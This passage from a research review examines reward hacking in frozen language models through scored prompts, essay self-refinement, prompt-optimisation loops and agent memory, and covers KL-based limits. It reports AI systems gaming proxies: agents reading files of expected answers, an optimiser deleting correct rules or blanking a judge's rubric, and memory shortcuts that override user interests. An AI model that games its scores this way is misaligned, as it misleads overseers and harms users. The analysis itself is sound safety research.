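The match is exact only under strong assumptions. The model must have a single layer and use linear attention, which uses the similarities between queries and keys directly as weights. Its output layer must compare the hidden state directly with the embeddings, and the scores must have their average subtracted. Real language models have many layers, and the prompts in the experiments showed raw scores, so Kaneko and Baldwin describe the general relationship as a structural analogy.

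Real models also use softmax attention, which turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1. In the corresponding construction, each output's weight is proportional to exp(rᵢ/τ), where τ is a constant called the temperature. With τ = 2, the four answers would receive weights of 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. This version still favours D, but it also pulls slightly towards A, whereas REINFORCE pushes away from A.

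Other researchers have found similar constructions for other algorithms. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) prove that one linear attention block can carry out a step of SARSA, an algorithm that learns how much future reward each action leads to. The block takes in the numbers SARSA has learned so far, along with a record of recent actions and rewards, and returns updated numbers. They also trained small transformers to imitate these updates, and on new decision problems these transformers steered behaviour towards the best achievable returns.

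*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) gives a construction for a smoothed form of Q-learning, a related algorithm, and *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) studies softmax transformers that estimate future rewards from their context. This work shows that a network with fixed weights can run a learning algorithm and store the results outside those weights, but it does not show what a pretrained language model does with a scored prompt.

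### Evidence from pretrained models

Kaneko and Baldwin tested whether pretrained language models respond to scores as their theory predicts. Two of their four tasks are ordinary prompt optimisation, in which the model rewrites prompts to do better on DROP (reading comprehension questions) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For each input they sampled eight outputs, scored them, and placed them in the prompt with their scores. They then measured how much the probability of each output had risen or fallen.

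The table gives the Spearman correlation between an output's score and the change in its log-probability. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | DROP | GSM8K | DROP, scores shuffled | GSM8K, scores shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.74 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
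| Olmo 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

Across the four tasks, the correlations range from 0.44 to 0.74. The larger model follows the scores more closely in both the Llama and Olmo families. If this pattern holds more widely, more capable models will be better at optimising whatever score a developer shows them, even if that score is wrong.

The shuffled columns come from a control in which Kaneko and Baldwin kept the outputs but reassigned their scores at random. The correlation fell almost to zero, and they conclude that the models respond to the written numbers and not to the quality of the outputs. This follows if they compared the changes in probability with the original scores. If they compared them with the shuffled scores, the result would be evidence against their conclusion, because a model that followed the written numbers should still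 correlate with them. It is unclear from their description which scores they used.

A separate test on DROP avoids this ambiguity. Averaged across models, the correlation was 0.63 when the prompt showed scores as decimals, 0.52 when it spelled them out in words, and 0.06 when it left them out. Ten rounds with decimal scores raised performance by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.02 without scores. Most of the gain therefore depended on showing the scores along with the earlier outputs.

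Kaneko and Baldwin also looked for the mechanism inside the models. Transformers compute attention in parallel units called heads, and in each model they found 7 to 31 heads whose matches between query and key closely tracked the scores. Multiplying the output of these heads by 1.5 strengthened the correlation between score and probability change by 15% to 23%, and halving the output weakened it by 31% to 42%. The same interventions on randomly chosen heads changed the correlation by less than 5%. These results are better evidence than the correlations alone because they show that the heads contribute to the effect.

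When the prompt contained more outputs, the probability of each one changed less, roughly in proportion to 1/N, as the construction also predicts. This is weaker evidence because softmax attention divides a fixed total among everything in the prompt, so many other mechanisms would probably produce a similar decline.

To compare the prompt with actual training, Kaneko and Baldwin used the same eight scored samples for one REINFORCE update to the weights. They measured the cosine similarity between the changes in log-probability that the two methods produced, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity exceeded 0.45 for every combination of model and task. Its average over models and tasks stayed between 0.41 and 0.55 when they varied the learning rate and the number of samples.

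These values show only partial agreement between the two methods. A cosine similarity of 0.45 means their directions are about 63 degrees apart. The comparison covers only the eight sampled outputs, and some agreement is expected because both methods favour high scores. Reinforcement learning also makes thousands of updates, so a match with one of them does not show that a prompt can change a model as much as full training can.

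The last experiment repeated the procedure for ten rounds on eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. No model's weights changed, but scores rose quickly over the early rounds and then levelled off. The published curve averages all four tasks, so it does not show when scores on the two ordinary tasks levelled off.

Together, the experiments are strong evidence that a shift towards a reward can build up without weight updates. They are not evidence of over-optimisation, because the scores for DROP and GSM8K came from checking answers against known solutions, so a higher score usually meant a better result. An inflated score from a flawed reward model would look the same in a prompt as an accurate one. It is reasonable to expect the models to follow it too, but Kaneko and Baldwin did not test this.

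The mechanism also applies most directly to loops that show the model scores. TPO doesn't, so its rising scores probably have more to do with how the model interprets written advice.

### What the bound on a single update covers

Kaneko and Baldwin also prove a limit on how far one update can move the outputs. It might seem to rescue the argument, since a small shift would leave less room for over-optimisation. In their simplified model,

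KL(π_ICL ‖ π_ref) ≤ ½ · Λ · (η · r_max · y_max)²

where π_ref is the output distribution before the update and π_ICL the distribution after it. The largest score, ignoring its sign, is r_max, and y_max is the length of the longest embedding. Λ measures how sensitive the output distribution is to movements of the hidden state, at its most sensitive point along the path of the update.

The proof first shows that the attention update moves the hidden state by at most η · r_max · y_max, because the update averages the embeddings after multiplying each by its score and by η. It then shows that the resulting KL divergence is at most ½Λ(η · r_max · y_max)².

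This limit applies to one update. If each round starts where the last one ended, the movements can add up. Five equal steps in the same direction move the hidden state five times as far as one step. Because the bound depends on the square of the distance, it allows 25 times the divergence, or 2.5 nats if a single step allowed 0.1. The steps may instead shrink or cancel out, but the theorem does not require this. Kaneko and Baldwin state that the theorem does not guarantee a bounded cumulative shift or rule out a collapse of the outputs into a few repeated forms.

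The theorem also does not limit the harm from a single update, because the true reward does not appear in it. A scorer that gave its highest score to the worst output would leave r_max and y_max unchanged. An update with a small divergence can also do a lot of harm. If a model gives a confident wrong answer 10% of the time and an update raises this to 30%, the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats, but three times as many users receive the wrong answer.

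A developer could not use the formula to certify a particular loop, because it describes a single-layer model and a real language model has no single step size η to put into it.

### What frozen weights do secure

Frozen weights don't stop a loop from optimising a flawed reward, but they limit how far the effects spread. When the loop runs separately for each answer, the shift in outputs toward higher reward depends on text in the prompt and ends when the system discards that text.

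The shift usually ends with the conversation, but it can last longer if a memory feature copies text from the loop into later conversations or a developer uses the loop's answers as training data. A developer can easily keep every version of saved text, compare them, and return to an earlier one. A developer can also restore an earlier copy of a model's weights, but Wahi points out that exploits are harder to find in weights than in text, and that changes in behaviour are harder to trace to a particular training decision.

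Frozen weights also leave the model's behaviour on other inputs unchanged. Given a different prompt x′ without any text from the loop, the model still samples from π(y | x′; θ). Training can change this distribution, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. If a reward model scores confident answers to history questions higher, for example, training on those questions could also make the model more confident about medicine.

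This isolation prevents an error on one question from affecting the answers to others, but it does not make errors rarer. If a loop selects an exploit for 2% of questions, it will produce 2,000 bad answers over 100,000 questions.

Leaving the weights unchanged does let a developer replace a faulty reward model without retraining the language model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes this kind of flexibility as an advantage of inference-time alignment, which can adapt as objectives and reward targets change. If the optimisation loop runs separately for each answer, the new reward model takes effect with the next question. A developer who had trained the language model on the faulty reward would have to retrain it or return to an earlier version.

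Replacing the reward model depends on someone noticing the fault, and it does not correct answers users have already received. Any saved prompt that the old model helped select also needs review, because replacing the model does not change the prompt's text. The new reward model will also have errors, and the repair itself can introduce them, as overcorrecting the length bias did.

Finally, answers written by a frozen model tend to stay fluent. Lin and Zhang describe sampling-based methods' dependence on the base model's ability to write good candidates as a limitation, but this dependence also makes nonsense unlikely. This is useful because Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that leading reward models can score gibberish above good answers. Fluency does not protect against other errors, such as scoring confident wrong answers above correct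 ones that open with a hedge. A frozen model can easily write confident wrong answers, and a critique that asks for a more confident tone makes them more likely.

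## Reward hacking observed with frozen weights

Kaneko and Baldwin showed that frozen models follow the scores in their prompts, but on ordinary tasks those scores came from known solutions. Other researchers have run loops with less reliable scorers and compared the scores with a separate measure of quality. The most direct of these experiments tested loops that revise a single piece of writing. Much of the evidence on saved prompts comes from one practitioner's records.

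### The essay-editing experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit college application essays and paid people to rate the results. In each run, the same model was used as both author and judge, with a different prompt for each role.

The experiment started with 23 essays by human applicants. The judge and the author received the same rubric, which covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth of ideas, vividness of detail, and style. In each step, the judge wrote feedback on the current essay and scored it from 1 to 10 on each of these qualities and overall. The author then rewrote the essay using the feedback and scores. Each run produced five new versions of the essay, one per step.

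This loop writes one new essay per round and never picks the best of several, so the winner's curse can't explain its results. If the scores become inflated, the cause must be the rewriting or the judge.

To measure the true reward, Pan and colleagues recruited 23 annotators, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching the humanities. Three annotators rated each essay, using the same rubric as the judge. No annotator saw two versions from the same run, so nobody could give an essay credit for improving on an earlier draft. As a control, Pan and colleagues added an offline judge that used the same model and instructions, but it saw one essay at a time and its scores never reached the author.

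With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones. Human scores stagnated, then fell in the last step, while the judge's levelled off near their peak. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout.

This is clear reward hacking, because the proxy reward rose much further than the true reward. The evidence for over-optimisation is weaker, because the judge's scores had stopped rising when the human scores fell in the last step.

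Of the individual qualities scored, only conventions kept improving according to both the human raters and the judge. For depth, detail and style, human scores stopped improving after one step or fell in the last few steps. Grammar has clearer right and wrong answers than style, so the judge was most reliable where the rubric left least room for interpretation.

GPT-4 showed less reward hacking. Its judge still scored the intermediate essays higher than the human raters did, but the human scores rose in the later steps. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, though two models are too few to establish a trend. But a stronger model may also exploit the judge's remaining errors better, since Kaneko and Baldwin's larger models followed scores more closely.

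A limited search found no replication with human raters on models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

### Shared context between author and judge

Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the editing history each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three previous iterations, which gave four settings and 92 runs per model. With GPT-3.5, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones depended on whether the two histories matched:

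| | Judge sees 1 iteration | Judge sees 3 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Author sees 1 iteration | Clear gap | No significant gap |
| Author sees 3 iterations | No significant gap | Largest gap |

The amount of text in the prompt does not explain this pattern. A clear gap appeared when each role saw one iteration, but not in the two settings with unequal histories, even though one role in those settings saw more text.

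Pan and colleagues attribute the reward hacking to the author and the judge being the same model and so misapplying the rubric in the same ways. The edits then move towards an essay that both overrate. However, the offline judge was also the same model, and it rated the edited essays about as low as the human raters did. If the model always misapplied the rubric in these ways, the offline judge would have overrated the essays too.

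When the judge saw three iterations and the author saw one, the gap was not significant, so the judge's view of the history does not fully explain the inflation either. The inflation seems to have required both the judge and the author to see the same history. This conclusion is tentative because each setting started from only 23 essays, and a real gap can fail to reach significance in a sample that small.

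The reward model in TPO scores each answer without seeing the critiques that led to it, so a shared history can't inflate its scores. It can still have a fixed bias, such as a preference for long answers. A developer who uses a judge instead can remove the effect of history by starting the judge afresh in every round, or detect it by having a fresh copy rescore the final output. Neither step corrects a fixed bias, because a fresh copy has the same bias.

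*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that context distorts judgement. It tested ten models, including GPT-5, on tasks such as rating code. The models tended to rate code as more correct and less risky when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented the same code in a new conversation. Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect.

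The bias was stronger for bad code. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed their tests from patches that failed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when a model rated its patch in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn of the conversation where it wrote the patch, and 0.89 in the same reply as the patch. Letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias. Nobody rewrote the code between ratings, so the experiment shows how shared context distorts a single judgement but not how the distortion grows over rounds.

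In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a fresh session helps a reviewer find mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were planted errors with the share of planted errors that the review found. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. In the original session, a single review scored 27.1% and a second review scored 21.7%.

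Review in a fresh session was significantly better than a second review in the old session, but not significantly better than a single review. Song first reported an advantage over both, then excluded one run whose records could not be verified. The records of the other runs don't include the model's raw output either, so this is weak evidence. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a related experiment by Song in which a second round of review increased false positives by 62%. In a prompt-construction loop, a false positive would become advice to change something that was already right.

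### Side effects that the score leaves out

Another 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* by Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, uses the term in-context reward hacking for a different problem from the one in the essay experiment. As Pan, He and colleagues describe it, a language model repeatedly refined tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. The study used simulated humans instead of real readers.

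In the essay experiment, reward hacking meant that the judge's scores diverged from the human raters' scores, although both scored the same quality with the same rubric. In the tweet experiment, it meant harm to a second objective that the engagement score did not measure. The tweets would have become more toxic even if the engagement score had been perfectly accurate.

Such a side effect lowers the true reward only if the developer objects to it more than they value the gain. Suppose a loop raises a tweet's engagement from 20 to 40 and its toxicity from 1 to 4. If the true reward is engagement minus five times toxicity, it rises from 15 to 20. If toxicity counts ten times, the true reward falls from 10 to 0, and the loop has over-optimised.

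The two problems also need different checks. Independent raters who apply the judge's own rubric can expose an inflated essay score. They would not notice toxic tweets if the rubric covered only engagement, so someone has to decide in advance to measure toxicity.

Other studies have found reward hacking with different tasks and scorers. Pan, He and colleagues cite 2024 work by Xu and colleagues in which scores became more inflated as a model refined its own outputs. Xu and colleagues mostly measured quality against reference answers and used a human annotator in only one experiment. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to be honest can learn to game a badly specified task with no change to their weights.

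The problem can also become more common as optimisation continues. An earlier study in the appendix of *SpecBench* (2026) measured how often coding agents improved a proxy metric without improving performance on the real task. This happened in 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The agents were optimising programs, but the study's abstract does not state whether the agents' own weights stayed fixed. Even 10 steps is more than the two to five rounds that Li and colleagues ran with TPO, so these figures are weak evidence about loops with a very low cap.

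### Exploits in saved prompts

Persistent prompts can also pick up exploits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports several such cases from months of running prompt-optimisation loops in production. The loops improved prompts for reviewing contracts, checking legal compliance and assessing code. A language model proposed edits to a prompt, the system ran the edited prompt on test cases, and the scores partly determined whether the edit was kept.

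In the compliance tests, the system scored each answer on whether it classified a clause correctly, quoted the right passage and gave the right explanation. A judge compared the explanation with one written by a human reviewer. Wahi had already seen this judge fail a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. The agent and the human reviewer had agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a contract, but gave different valid reasons.

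The optimiser exploited this weakness by editing the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision in identifying defects did not change, so this is reward hacking without evidence of over-optimisation.

The original 23.1% may have been too low, because the judge was failing some correct explanations, and the preamble may have helped some of those to pass. The two rates also seem to cover different numbers of cases. With at most 19 cases in each compliance test set, 23.1% fits 3 out of 13, but 80.0% requires the number of cases to be a multiple of five. Part of the rise could therefore come from a change in which cases counted. Even so, a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have seen a large improvement although defect-finding had not improved.

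Two other edits did more damage:

- Software that converted human feedback into labels had marked some faulty contracts as compliant. An agent correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, and the system counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt, which improved agreement with the wrong labels and made the agent worse at its job.
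- In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a code judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for every quality. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's earlier ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the empty rubric as the best version. A human audit caught it.

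In both cases, the proxy reward improved while the prompt became less useful. One error came from the labels and the other from the code that processed the judge's output, so a better judge would not have prevented either.

Wahi's agents also cheated without any edit to the prompt. In early runs, they could open files in their working folder, including saved results that contained the expected answers. Agents that read these files scored 100% on a contract-analysis test. The same agent scored 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them.

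The loops that tuned judges had a related problem. Wahi adjusted a code-quality judge's prompt until its scores exactly matched human scores on 12 of the 15 directories in a subset (80%). On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched the reference scores on only 28 (51.9%). If the subset was part of the full set, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). The original rubric had matched 25 of the 54 (46.3%), so the final version gained three.

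Overfitting is the most likely explanation for much of the gap between 80% and 51.9%, but the labels also differed. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a language model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the labels. In another passage, Wahi gives the size of the tuning subset as 10 cases, so the exact comparison is uncertain.

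These observations come from one practitioner's production work, without a controlled comparison. Each pass rate comes from a single run, most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and all the models belonged to one family. The failures show that saved prompts can pick up exploits. Wahi recorded them as they came up during other work, so they don't establish how often this happens or whether other kinds of optimisation would have produced fewer exploits.

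### How a saved exploit spreads

A persistent prompt is reused, so Wahi's preamble instruction would apply to 10,000 new contracts just as it did to the few the optimiser used for testing.

The search for a persistent prompt also favours exploits that work on many inputs. Suppose a developer tests each version of a prompt on 20 cases. An instruction that gets one more case past the judge raises the pass rate by 5 percentage points, while a style that gets ten more past raises it by 50. The optimiser will select the second, which is also more likely to work on new inputs. Wahi similarly argues in the later framework paper that a shared instruction moves many outputs together, which can help the search find either a useful rule or a systematic scoring shortcut.

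If the same judge monitors the system after release, its scores will not reveal the exploit. The preamble that raised the pass rate during testing should also raise it in production, so the system would appear to have improved when it had not. Testing on new cases with the same judge can detect a prompt that overfits the old cases, but not one that exploits a preference the judge applies to every case.

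Some systems save records of past work instead of a single set of instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent that stores interactions that earned good feedback, and retrieves them for similar requests, can turn behaviour that worked under one set of conditions into a general strategy. An exploit stored in this kind of memory spreads to similar requests, whereas one in a system prompt can affect all requests.

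Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether models follow shortcuts in their memory. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one medical case, the history favoured calming the patient. When the new patient said they had been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

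Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had succeeded in the past over the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, no model did so, which is strong evidence that the saved text caused the behaviour. However, Shao and colleagues wrote the histories by hand, so the main test shows how models act on a misleading memory, not how often a system would build one itself. They report similar results when they instead simulated the interactions that produced the memory, but that version was harder to run at scale.

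In another experiment, a coding agent summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems and was then given harmful coding requests. With the saved strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of these requests, down from 99.4%, and their success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This loss of caution was not necessarily reward hacking, since the strategies were for solving real programming problems, but it shows that saved text can change behaviour on tasks outside the optimisation.

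### Reading, comparing and restoring saved text

The main reply to these concerns is that a developer can inspect saved text and undo changes to it.

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) tested how much reading an optimised prompt reveals. They used GEPA to optimise system prompts in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one setting, simulated users described false or speculative ideas, and the prompt included information about whether each user tended to trust AI advice. The reward favoured agreeing with trusting users.

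One of the resulting prompts instructed the model to check the user's history, confirm the suspicions of trusting users and debunk those of sceptical users. Across the three settings, most of the prompts that caused frequent reward hacking described the exploit in plain language. A language model then removed the harmful instructions and left the rest. This generally reduced reward hacking and improved true performance, because the optimised prompts also contained useful advice.

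The method had two weaknesses. In a few cases, the cleaned prompt kept some wording that still caused reward hacking, though less than before. An optimised prompt also may not mention an exploit that the model was already using. In an early version of one setting, the model was supposed to criticise its own word puzzles, but the reward favoured leaving out the criticism. The model often left it out before any optimisation, so no instruction was needed.

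Exploits were also easier to detect in these settings than in many real ones, because the experimenters knew which exploit to look for. Wahi's preamble would be harder to spot, because an instruction to open each explanation with standard terms looks like a reasonable house style. To recognise it as an exploit, a reader would have to know that the judge overvalues those terms or see that the agent had not become better at finding defects.

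A developer can see some changes only by comparing versions of the prompt. After the optimiser deleted the tax rules, the remaining prompt could have looked complete to someone who had never seen the old one. Comparing the two would immediately show the missing lines, which the developer could then restore word for word.

Even a careful reader may misjudge the effect of an edit to an agent's instructions. Wahi describes an agent that kept trying to open files although it had no tools to do so, which caused four test cases to time out. Two of them still timed out after an instruction not to open files was added below an older instruction to read a file first. All four worked once Wahi moved almost the same instruction to the top of the section and stated that it took priority. A reviewer could easily have approved the first version as a complete fix.

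For this reason, Wahi's system tests each edit after applying it and automatically restores the old prompt if the pass rate on the training cases falls. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, it reversed six edits that a language-model reviewer had approved, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. This protects against edits that lower the proxy reward, but the preamble edit raised it, so the test would have kept the exploit. An automatic rollback can catch reward hacking only if it relies on a measure that the optimiser has not learned to satisfy.

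Restoring an earlier prompt may not remove the exploit if the system also keeps a memory. If it stored answers produced with the faulty prompt as examples of successful work, the developer has to remove those too, or the exploit can return through a later prompt.

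## How far a frozen model can be moved, and what distance says about error

Essay editing and saved prompts both produced reward hacking with frozen weights. Freezing the weights could still make the hacking less severe if it kept outputs close to what the model would have written anyway. The reward model learned from similar text, so its errors on those outputs should be smaller. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also gives this as the main reason for using a KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

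This reasoning holds for a prompt-construction loop only if the loop cannot move the outputs far and a small move cannot lead to large errors.

### The limit for best-of-n

Best-of-n can move the outputs only a limited distance because it always returns an answer that the base model wrote. If the base model gives an answer with probability p, the chance of finding it among n draws is at most n times p. Best-of-5 can make an answer at most five times as likely, so an exploit that the base model writes for 1 question in 1,000 would reach the user for at most 5 in 1,000.

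The KL divergence has a limit too:

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.81 nats for n = 5, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. We can derive the formula by giving each answer a position u between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means it scores higher than 90% of what the base model writes. For a single draw, every position is equally likely. The highest of n draws has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by that amount. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the highest of n draws, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

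Many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, treated the formula as the exact KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time as n grows, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in n draws, as is usual for long answers.

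### Limits on text and limits on behaviour

No similar formula covers a prompt-construction loop, because a new prompt changes the distribution the model samples from. Suppose a model answers in French once in 10,000 times, and adding "Answer in French" raises this to 99%. That instruction moves the output distribution by at least 9 nats. Best-of-n would need more than 20,000 draws for its limit to reach 9 nats.

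Wahi's framework paper separates limits on a prompt's text from limits on the behaviour it produces. A maximum length makes the number of possible prompts finite, but the number of tokens does not usefully limit the KL divergence. A limit on edits has the same problem, because one edit can replace a large block of text and a limit per round lets many small edits add up. Such limits can still make changes easier to review, and Wahi's production loops used them for this purpose.

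Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how much a very short prompt can change a model's next-token prediction. For each passage from Wikipedia, they chose a target token and searched for a prefix of at most ten tokens that would make it the model's most likely next token. On three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, they succeeded for at least 85% of targets drawn from the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely before the prefix was added. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prefix of four tokens or fewer.

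With targets drawn from the whole vocabulary, the prefix search reached only 46% on Falcon-7b, one of the smaller models. Among the targets it reached, unlikely tokens needed prefixes about as long as likely tokens did. An output's low starting probability is therefore poor evidence that no short prefix can produce it.

These experiments concern single tokens and older models. For prefixes of four or more tokens, the search also used gradients, so a gradient-free loop might not find the same prefixes. Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit on the internal output of one attention layer. This limit depends on prompt length, the layer's weights and the size of the embeddings, and it does not convert into a KL limit for a whole model.

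More recently, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) found that prompts often fail to produce a desired result. In *GenCtrl*, they treat a conversation as a control problem and ask which values of a measured property, such as formality or length, a user can reach from a given starting prompt. They call a model controllable over a set of values if a user can reach all of them from every starting prompt. The language and image models they tested were seldom controllable, even on simple tasks, and results varied greatly with the model and task.

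This shows that prompting is unreliable, but not that it is safe. A user who wants a particular level of formality needs the prompt to produce exactly that level, whereas a loop that optimises a flawed reward can succeed with any exploit it finds.

Cheng and colleagues' method also shows why sampling cannot easily rule exploits out. They divide the possible results into N groups and ignore any group that sampled inputs reach with probability below p. To find all the remaining groups with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at least

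log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

samples, and never fewer than N. With ten groups, p = 5% and δ = 5%, 104 samples are enough. But an exploit that appears for 1 prompt in 1,000 falls below the 5% cut-off, and an optimiser that favours high scores may find it anyway.

Most loops combine a new prompt with selection, and the best-of-n limit then applies only to the selection. Suppose the base model writes a certain exploit 1% of the time. A rewritten prompt raises this to 10%, a move of 0.14 nats if nothing else changes. Picking the best of six or seven new answers then raises it to about 50%, a further 0.51 nats. With the original prompt, best-of-7 would have returned the exploit only 7% of the time. The direct distance from 1% to 50% is 1.61 nats, about two and a half times the sum of the two moves. Wahi points out that small KL limits on the separate steps of a pipeline cannot simply be added to limit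 the whole.

### What Gao and colleagues' curves show about distance

A prompt-construction loop can therefore move a frozen model a long way. Whether this matters depends on how closely the reward model's errors track that distance. The best-known evidence comes from Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments with GPT-3 models.

In these experiments, a large reward model stood in for human raters, and its score was treated as the true, or "gold", reward. The researchers used best-of-n or reinforcement learning to optimise answers against proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and recorded the gold reward as the distance from the starting model grew.

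With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's gold reward set to 0, these formulas fitted the results:

- For best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial gain and β the later decline, and both vary by method. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold reward would peak at the hacking threshold of 4 nats and return to its starting level at 16 nats.

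Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold reward fell more slowly. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaked.

These results support the idea that errors grow with distance, but only within one method, because at the same KL divergence reinforcement learning produced less improvement and less over-optimisation than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting model, so its KL divergence grows roughly with log n. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the last, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

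The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy reward instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimisation across methods, because some changes increase it without affecting either reward, and a small change in the right direction can greatly affect behaviour.

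A developer who measured 2 nats of movement in a prompt-construction loop therefore could not read the expected gold reward off either curve. Neither formula was fitted to such a loop, and each round of the loop also builds on the last. The reinforcement learning formula is especially uncertain at small distances because its slope becomes infinite at zero, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there.

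### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, which also train the weights. The formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

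There is now also a theoretical explanation for how the proxy reward grows. Gao and colleagues found that at larger distances it rose roughly in proportion to d. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if very high and very low scores are about as rare under the base model as in a normal distribution, no method can raise the average proxy reward by more than

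√(2σ² · KL)

where σ measures the spread of the base model's scores. With σ = 1, a move of 0.81 nats allows a gain of at most 1.27. Best-of-5 with normally distributed scores actually gains 1.16, so it comes close to the limit.

This result also covers prompts, provided that the KL divergence is measurable. However, it limits the proxy reward and does not show whether the true reward rises with it. Mroueh extends the analysis to the true reward and finds that it improves less when the proxy overestimates the outputs that optimisation favours.

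### A limit on added error

Wahi uses a simpler argument to connect distance with error. Let the proxy gap be the average proxy reward minus the average true reward. If the error on any single output always lies within a range of width M, steering can change the proxy gap by at most

M · √(KL/2)

The proof first bounds the change in average error using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any set of outputs. If this distance is 0.1, steering can at worst move 10% of the probability from the outputs with the lowest error to those with the highest, so the average error changes by at most 0.1 × M. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then shows that this distance is at most √(KL/2).

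Suppose both rewards run from 0 to 1. The error then lies between −1 and 1, so M is 2. A move of 0.02 nats can add at most 0.2 to the proxy gap. The gap cannot change by more than 2, so the formula gives no useful bound beyond 2 nats. At 5.9 nats, the limit for best-of-1,000, it gives 3.4.

For best-of-n, Mroueh bounds the total variation distance directly. At n = 5 the bound is 0.535, compared with 0.636 from Pinsker's inequality. This lowers the bound on the added gap from 1.27 to 1.07, which is still larger than the whole reward scale.

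A small measured KL divergence protects against harm. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, a move of 0.02 nats can lower or raise its average by at most 0.1. A distance limit strict enough to rule out serious harm therefore also rules out most of the improvement the developer wanted.

The limit also applies only to an average over all inputs. An average of 0.02 nats could mean that 99 questions in 100 have not changed and one has moved by 2 nats, a distance at which the formula gives no useful limit.

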